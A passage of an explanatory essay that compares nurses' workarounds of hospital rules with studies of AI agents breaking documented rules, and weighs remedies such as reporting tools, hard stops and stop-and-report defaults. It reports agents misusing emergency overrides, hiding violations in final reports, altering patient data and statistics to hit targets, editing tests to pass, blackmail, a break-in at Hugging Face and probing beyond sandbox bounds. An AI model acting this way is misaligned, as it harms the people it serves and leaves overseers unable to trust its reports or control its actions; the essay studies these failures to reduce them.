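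Agents most often broke the rules by using an emergency option in the software. A document specified when staff could use it, for example only during an active incident, but the software did not enforce these conditions, and the situation in the task never met them. Agents used such an option in 52 of the 178 violations after the normal route was blocked, and in another 11 without trying the normal route. Similarly, a nurse can override a dispensing cabinet to get a drug that is not urgent, because the cabinet does not enforce the conditions for an override.

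In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. The agent stopped and reported the missing signature. After the second reminder, it noted that the documents reserved the emergency option for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, but used it anyway. When the user stated the same rule, the model withheld the payment through six reminders.

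Some of the violations were more like slips than workarounds. In 37 of the 178, the agent carried out the forbidden action as a test or by mistake, and in others it misidentified the protected item. No human checked the judge's labels. The judge labelled 21 runs twice and mostly gave the same labels, but that measures consistency more than accuracy.

The agents' final reports often concealed what had happened. Adding up the published counts for the same 178 violations gives:

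| Final report | Runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
| Left it out | 2 |

A user who relied on these reports would have learned of 67 of the violations (38%). The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose violations least often. Hospitals have the same difficulty finding out about copied barcodes.

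### What persistence adds

The reminders were only part of the effect. Of the 439 cases in which an agent broke a rule only with persistence, half came before any reminder, when the agent had seen only the opening instructions. Sending just the label, with no instruction to continue, made a significant difference in only one of 24 comparisons, so being told to finish seems to matter more than getting another turn.

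The effect also depended on the type of rule. Persistence raised document-rule violations by 22 points when the rule required approval or review before a change. It added only three points for rules against sending data outside the organisation, but agents already broke 43% of those rules without persistence.

In their second study, Lee and colleagues tested whether an attentive user makes a difference. They used three tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by breaking a documented rule: deleting records under a legal hold, releasing software without approval, and sending a partner customer details protected by the privacy policy. They tested three open models and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all four, persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%.

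The researchers then kept persistence on and added a scripted user who replied whenever the agent finished a step or tried to stop. None of the replies mentioned the task or its rules.

| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0% |
| Agent alone, with persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| User says nothing | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| User tells it to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
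| User says they trust it | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| User asks why it did what it did | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Violations were lowest with the user who asked for reasons. For the open models, violations were almost as common with the user who expressed trust as with no user. It is less certain that the questions themselves helped, because the silent user's runs had 68 violations in 144, compared with 60 for the questioning user, and that difference could be chance. Every run with a user also paused once for approval of the agent's first change. The pause did not block anything, but it may account for some of the improvement over leaving the agent alone.

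The questions cut the open models' violations from 56% to 21% in the records task, but in the software task agents still broke the rule in 71% of runs, down from 98%.

Asking the agent to keep notes on the basis for each decision provided part of the benefit of a questioning user when no user was present. In the three models tested this way, violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% with the questioning user. One model kept the notes in every run but broke the rules just as often.

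Developers have good reason to want persistence. On a separate set of difficult optimisation problems, the added instructions raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. Developers can also train models to be persistent, which neither study tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that posted results publicly against its instructions. OpenAI then paused access and added safeguards.

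### Performance targets and the price of obeying

Agents also break rules to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in health care and drug research. Each gives the agent a role with ethical, legal or safety duties and a performance target. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model decided, without evidence, that the records of the other 25 probably contained data entry errors, and changed their test results.

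The 2026 revision covers 12 models, five of them commercial. Their violation rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine had rates of 25% or above. From older to newer versions, the rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in four. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5.

Each scenario had two wordings, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only described what was at stake. In the completed pairs, agents broke the rules in about 34% of runs with the order and 29% without it. Most of the violations therefore did not depend on a direct order.

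The setting made a much larger difference. In two scenarios, the agent had to check whether experimental results passed a statistical threshold and then write a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own violations. The 11 models that had any rated 247 of 298 (83%) as unethical. Models can therefore usually classify the behaviour when asked, but this does not show that they made a similar judgement while working. Models also scored all the runs in this study, without human verification, although at least three of the four model judges agreed on 96.5% of them.

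Sometimes a rule makes a task more expensive without blocking it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required certified suppliers for large orders. Printer toner cost at least $5,200 from a certified supplier and at least $2,800 from an uncertified one. When the prompt stated the requirement but mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time.

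The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, equal to the saving from breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's to 48%, while compliance did not change for five models. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres where more parents picked up their children late after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated it as a price.

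Pressure from managers and other employees also led to many violations. In 96% of the study's more than 6,000 violations, the agent gave a reason that mentioned the rule. These agents were more open than those in Unfinished-Bench, but this study measured whether agents mentioned the rule when choosing a supplier, while Unfinished-Bench measured whether they admitted in a final report that they had broken it.

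### Rules that drop out of the agent's context

Other agents break rules because the rules are no longer in their context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. To stay within that limit, software for long tasks replaces older text with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the goal but leaves out the prohibitions.

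In one task, the operator asks the agent to plan how to undo a failed software release, but not to carry out the plan. If a trial run fails, the agent must report the problem and wait for the person in charge. The trial fails, and the software then offers a direct way to undo the release. The agent went ahead when the summary omitted the prohibition, but the same model asked the person in charge for permission when the summary kept it.

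Across ten kinds of task and five models, agents took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs when the rule had dropped out of the text. None did when the researchers repeated the tasks with the rule in place. In four of these kinds of task, the researchers also tested whether the violations came from losing the rule or from shortening the text. A summary that kept the rules led to no violations in 100 runs, while one that omitted them led to violations in 87%.

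The zeros may be too encouraging. In an earlier experiment with six other kinds of task, agents broke a rule they still had in 9.3% of runs when the forbidden action was available. The tasks that produced the zeros were also easier to do properly than those in Unfinished-Bench, because the agent always had a permitted way to proceed and could ask someone.

GLM 5.3 Flash, the one model in both studies, broke document rules in 5.2% of its Unfinished-Bench runs with persistence, but took the forbidden action in 42% of the runs where the rule had disappeared. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but losing a rule seems to be a greater danger than disobeying a visible one for a model that usually follows the rules in front of it. A better summary would have helped gpt-oss-120b little, since it broke nine in ten of the document rules.

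Like the agency nurse who did not know about the second nurse's check, these agents were not trying to get past a rule, so their behaviour is not a workaround as Debono and colleagues define it.

### When a permitted route exists

AI agents sometimes break rules even when they could finish the task without doing so. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer would pay for a walker and ordering it. A program confirmed that every required outcome in each simulation could be reached without breaking a rule. The agent had to work out how by contacting insurers, clinics and suppliers.

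Fourteen models, most of them commercial, attempted each case three times. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of its runs.

In 164 of the 254 runs, the agent acted without a permission it needed. Across the whole study, most missing permissions concerned the patient's consent. Asking for consent is a small extra step in a process the agent can still follow, much like scanning a wristband before giving a drug. The patient gets the walker whether or not the agent asks, so a test that checked only for that outcome would have counted these runs as successes.

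When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route to completing the task within the rules, the share of runs that did so rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. They conclude that the main problem was finding the route, although the figures don't separate runs that broke a rule from runs that failed without breaking one.

### Rules that are right by construction

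Unfinished-Bench gives the agent nobody to ask, whereas on most hospital wards a nurse can often phone the pharmacy or find a colleague, even if she has to wait. The agent can comply only by stopping, so the results can't show how many of the violating agents would have asked for approval if they could. In *The Missing Boundary*, agents could ask for approval, and some did.

Studies of tasks that a rule makes impossible also include few commercial models. Lee and colleagues tested none in Unfinished-Bench and one in the second study. Five of the 12 models tested under performance targets were commercial, and their rule-breaking rates ranged from zero to the highest of the 12, so results for open models are a poor guide to any particular commercial model. None of these rates estimates how often agents break rules in real offices, because the researchers designed the tasks to make goals and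 rules conflict.

The largest difference from hospitals is that the rule in Unfinished-Bench is always right. The program counts every change to the protected item as a violation, and no task contains a good reason to make one. Stopping does little harm, since the user gets only slightly less than they asked for. The version without a rule can reveal an agent that is too cautious, but no task includes a case in which obeying a rule would hurt someone.

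Hospital rules are often wrong for a particular patient, which is why reviewers accepted many of the doctors' overrides. These tests of AI agents would have counted every justified override as a violation. They therefore can't distinguish an agent that would break any rule to finish a task from one that would break only a rule that was doing harm.

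## What hospital experience suggests for rules given to AI agents

Boston Medical Center quieted its monitors mainly by changing what set off an alarm, and Vanderbilt changed a search screen so that nurses were less likely to reach a paralysing drug by accident. Neither hospital relied only on telling staff to be more careful. Companies that write rules for AI agents can also change the conditions in which an agent meets a rule. The hospital cases suggest four ways to do this:

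1. Remove obstacles that protect nobody.
2. Provide a permitted exception and someone to ask.
3. Record every exception, and have the rule's owner review it.
4. Keep hard stops for a few cases, and track what they delay.

Researchers have tested parts of each proposal on AI agents, mostly in 2026.

### Removing obstacles that protect nobody

A coding agent facing a faulty test is in much the same position as a nurse whose drug has no barcode. If the right answer is 2 but the test expects 3, a correct program fails, and the agent can pass only by cheating.

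Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight AI models nine programming problems with faulty tests. They cheated in 23.6% of runs, either by writing the expected answers into the program or by editing the tests. They almost never cheated on nine problems with sound tests, which suggests that the faulty tests prompted most of the cheating. Gomez had dropped six other models that rarely cheated in a first screening, so 23.6% is too high an estimate for models in general.

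Gomez also describes a much more serious case, in which OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the tasks were impossible as OpenAI had set them up. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the discussion on a message board the agents had improvised. OpenAI later named difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the break-in.

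A company can't treat every broken rule as an obstacle, because agents also break rules that protect people, such as a ban on deleting records under a legal hold. Hospitals can ask whether careful staff also use a workaround, and companies can ask whether careful agents break the same rule. In Unfinished-Bench, half the models rarely broke the documented rules, which suggests that the rules were workable and the other models were at fault.

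Sometimes an agent fails to find the rule it is supposed to follow. In one set-up in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, the software had to retrieve the relevant section of the rules. It violated the rules in 17.1% of the 111 cases where it retrieved nothing relevant and in 10.3% of the other 513. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and most violations happened after the agent had retrieved the right section, so better retrieval would solve only part of the problem.

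### Giving the agent someone to ask

Gomez also tested three ways of discouraging the cheating, with 360 runs for each. Some agents had a tool for reporting suspected faults to an independent authority, some had a written policy that banned editing tests or writing in the answers, and some had both.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
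| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models never cheated, and the remaining cheating all came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated slightly more with either measure alone than with neither. Agents that filed a report cheated in only 2 of 154 cases. The share of problems solved correctly did not fall (50.6% with neither measure, 52.5% with both).

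Gomez summarises an earlier study in which ten models faced a scenario where they could blackmail someone. The study borrowed from crime prevention the idea of changing the situation rather than the person. Adding a reporting channel cut harmful actions from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave older models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Letting the agent end the task and flag it for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

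The reporting tool may not explain all of the results in Gomez's experiment. Its instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the results combine the effect of having somewhere to report with the effect of being told to report. The nine problems also came from a single set of programming contests.

Agents in these experiments could report a problem, but the experiments did not test a permitted exception. Agents in Unfinished-Bench often misused the emergency options, so an exception would be safer if a person had to approve it or the software checked the condition itself, for example by offering the emergency option only while an incident was open.

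Asking also takes a person's time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a person's attention. If a wrong payment costs $500 to fix and a person's check costs $20, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 4% (20/500). If it estimates that chance at 2% when it is really 10%, it will go ahead without asking, and 1,000 such payments will cost about $50,000 in errors instead of $20,000 in checks. The study found that some models were overconfident, others asked about decisions they could have handled, and models differed widely in how readily they asked.

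Handing work to a person can also make it slower. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. When the AI passed a chat to a person for technical reasons, customers were about as satisfied as those who dealt with a person throughout, but the chats took 19.1% longer. People were much less able to rescue a chat once the customer was upset, which is a reason to hand over early.

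### Records that the agent does not write

Agents' final reports disclosed so few of the violations in Unfinished-Bench that a company can't rely on them to learn about exceptions.

An agent's stated reasons are a better guide but don't reveal every violation. In their study of purchasing agents, Okamoto and colleagues found that agents did not mention the rule in 1.6% to 7.4% of their violations, depending on the model. The two models with the highest percentages were among the four that broke the rule least. A company that picks an agent because it rarely breaks rules may therefore find its few violations harder to spot. Software should record what the agent did, and the agent's explanation can be added to that record.

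Agents' reports help the owner of a rule find what is wrong with it. In the 720 of Gomez's runs where agents had the reporting tool, monitoring their reasoning and code comments identified the faulty test in 275 runs, and adding the reports raised this to 348. Across the whole experiment, 99.4% of the reports were about the real fault, compared with 85.8% of the concerns found by monitoring.

But agents with the tool filed a report in only 16.4% of runs, or 26.4% if they also had the policy, although every problem had a faulty test. That is still more often than the nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched, who drew attention to the cause of 7% of their problems, though the situations are very different. Agents may also file false reports. Gomez cites research in which competing agents used a reporting system to get rid of rivals, so someone has to check what a report claims.

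None of these studies checked whether anyone fixed the reported faults. In hospitals, nurses stopped suggesting changes when managers ignored them. An agent with no memory of earlier runs won't become discouraged, but it may file the same report every day until someone acts on it.

### Hard stops and what they delay

An airline's customer-service agent may have to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) describes software that turns this rule into a hard stop by hiding the tools for changing a booking until the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

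Sikaroudi tested it on 50 airline tasks in which another AI model played the customer. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the customer told it to "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again. The runs used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1.

| Model | Rule applied by | Tasks completed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
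| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Instruction only | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Hard stop | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction only | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard stop | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The counts of zero violations follow from the design, because the hard stop and the violation count use the same definition of "yes". That definition would also count "yes, but not that one" as a yes. The test is more informative about how the hard stop affected task completion. With it, Haiku completed seven fewer tasks and GPT-4.1 completed two more, though both differences could be chance.

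Sikaroudi read the 13 cases in which Haiku succeeded without the hard stop but failed with it. In 11 of them, the agent with the hard stop gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Before running GPT-4.1, Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. This may be why GPT-4.1 lost no tasks to the hard stop, though the change of model could also explain it.

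The completion figures also overstate how well the agent did without the hard stop. In the first round of Haiku runs, it made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of these still earned full marks because the final booking matched the test's expected result. If the same proportion held in the other rounds, about 18 of its 112 completed tasks broke the rule (29 × 8/13). That would leave about 94 completed properly, fewer than the 105 with the hard stop.

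Hard stops work less well when software has to make a judgement. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared showing an agent the state of its task, warning it about a violation, and blocking the violation. On another set of airline tasks, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, completed 39% with only the conversation to go on, 52% when the software displayed the state of the task, 49% with a warning it could override and 54% with a hard stop. The hard stop blocked every change that broke the policy, but the model completed only slightly more tasks with it than with the softer versions. A smaller model that rarely broke the policy gained nothing from the hard stop.

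In a different test, agents had to recognise from ordinary text when to act. The hard stop lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%, because it blocked about 22 choices in each run, 17 of which were correct.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a hard stop helps when violations are common and software can recognise them reliably. Confirming a booking change meets both conditions, and after a wrong refusal the customer only has to answer one more question. A hard stop was less suitable for the warfarin warning in Philadelphia because the software couldn't tell which patients needed both drugs.

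A company should also track what work its hard stops block. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the software blocked 86 actions but the agent wasn't notified until the next turn, and 70 of its replies read as though the work was done. When the agent was notified immediately, none of its 89 replies did. Errors in the software's record of the task can also make it block correct work, with no way to override it. The researchers found that an automatic check could detect these errors, and that switching from blocking to advising in those cases prevented the wrong refusals.

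### Rules with reasons and rules without

Suppose a company tells its agent not to delete invoices less than seven years old, and the agent finds scanned receipts, which the rule doesn't mention. With only the rule, it may delete them. If the company adds that tax auditors may ask for proof of purchase, the agent can work out that it should keep the receipts. But it can also conclude that deleting the 2023 invoices is fine because the auditors have already finished with that year.

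Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document about how their models should behave, and both documents combine reasons with fixed limits. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its thinking and asks the model to use judgement. It also sets a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which the model should keep to even if it can't answer an argument against them. OpenAI's Model Spec also explains many of its rules, but puts more weight on a ranking of authority. Developers and users can change many default behaviours, but some rules apply whatever they ask.

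As written, these fixed limits resemble hard stops, but they work differently. Concordat withholds the tool needed to make a change, so the agent can't make it whatever it concludes, whereas a limit in a constitution holds only if training has made the model follow it.

Some evidence suggests that reasons help in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's models in scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI did not take the unethical option cut misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), reduced it to about 1%. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised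 a person on an ethical dilemma worked as well.

This is Anthropic's research on its own models, and it covers serious misconduct, not everyday office rules. It is also about reasons a model learns in training, which may not work like reasons written beside a rule in a company document.

Information given alongside a rule can weaken its effect, as the fine did in the purchasing study. Okamoto and colleagues found that the wording mattered too. Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier when the prompt said that the state "requires" one, but did so only 40% of the time when the prompt merely said that a regulation covered such purchases. Neither change explained what the rule protects, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of giving reasons. But it suggests that a company should state a rule as a command even when it also gives the reason. The company should also say who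 may decide that the reason no longer applies. In the invoice example, that could be the finance manager, whom the agent could ask before deleting anything.

### Where the comparison with nurses fails

A nurse can lose her licence and has to answer for her decisions, as Vaught did in court. She can see the patient, and colleagues who have worked with her for years know how far to trust her judgement. An agent usually sees only what its tools display, and the reasons it gives for an action may not be what caused it.

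A nurse who wrongly decides that a rule doesn't apply affects the patients in her care, but a company that runs one model on 50,000 invoices a day can repeat the same mistake 500 times in a day if the model misreads an exception that seems to fit 1% of them. Judgements about one model also don't carry over to the next. Under identical conditions, the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested obeyed the purchasing rule at rates ranging from 43.5% to 89.5%.

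Agents also don't tire or run short of colleagues, so the hospital evidence on staffing is a poor guide to their behavior. Pressure from customers can lead agents to break rules more often, but the effect depends on the form of the pressure. In *The Harness Is the Model*, an impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets raised the violation rate only from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. Impatient customers had a much larger effect in Sikaroudi's study, perhaps because their demand to "just do it" could be taken as the consent that the rule required.

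Agents have some advantages over clinicians. A company can run the same difficult case 1,000 times before trusting an agent with it, and a correction can reach every copy at once. But retraining may fix only the cases that someone thought to test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in their test lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate audits. Training can also produce something like drift. Gomez reports that agents in one OpenAI training run made more and more attempts to probe systems outside their bounds, and that the training had rewarded these attempts.

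A nurse's justified exception to a rule is therefore weak support for letting an AI agent make its own exceptions. The four proposals depend less on the comparison between nurses and agents, because none of them requires the agent to judge well when to break a rule.

### Should an agent stop even when the rule is bad?

Some people would go further and have agents always stop and report, however bad the rule. *SIGMA* (2026) includes sample rules of this kind for an AI model. Under these rules, a model given a persuasive argument for breaking a rule should keep complying and, if possible, pass the argument to the people responsible for it. The model should not accept that breaking the rule "just this once" is harmless, or redefine its terms so that the rule no longer applies. If the model is unsure whether an action breaks a rule, it should treat the action as a possible violation.

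The faulty programming tests are a good argument for having agents report faults instead of working around them. Agents edited the test files in 95 runs, and in 70 of these they submitted a correct program. Those 70 cases were close to a nurse's well-meant workaround, since the user got a working program, but Gomez still counted the edits as cheating. When an agent quietly edits a test, the test's owner may not learn that it was wrong, and can't easily tell an honest repair from an edit that hides a bad program. Reporting the fault avoids both risks, and in Gomez's experiment the agents with a reporting tool and a policy solved just as many problems.

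Telling an agent to stop can also work without a special tool. Zhong and colleagues compared prompts for coding tasks with contradictory tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. When the prompt told them to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

The case for always stopping is weaker when a delay does harm. In these coding tests, an agent that stopped left a program unfinished, but if an agent manages a hospital pharmacy's orders and a rule blocks an urgent delivery of insulin at night, a patient may go without. An agent that treats every doubt as a possible violation will also ask permission for work that was already allowed.

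For most office work today, stopping and reporting is the better default, because a delay such as a late invoice does little damage and there is little evidence that agents can be trusted to make their own exceptions. For urgent work, the owner of the rule should decide the exceptions in advance. In the insulin example, the pharmacy would have to name the person on call, say how long the agent should wait for an answer, and list what it may do if none comes, such as ordering from a second approved supplier.
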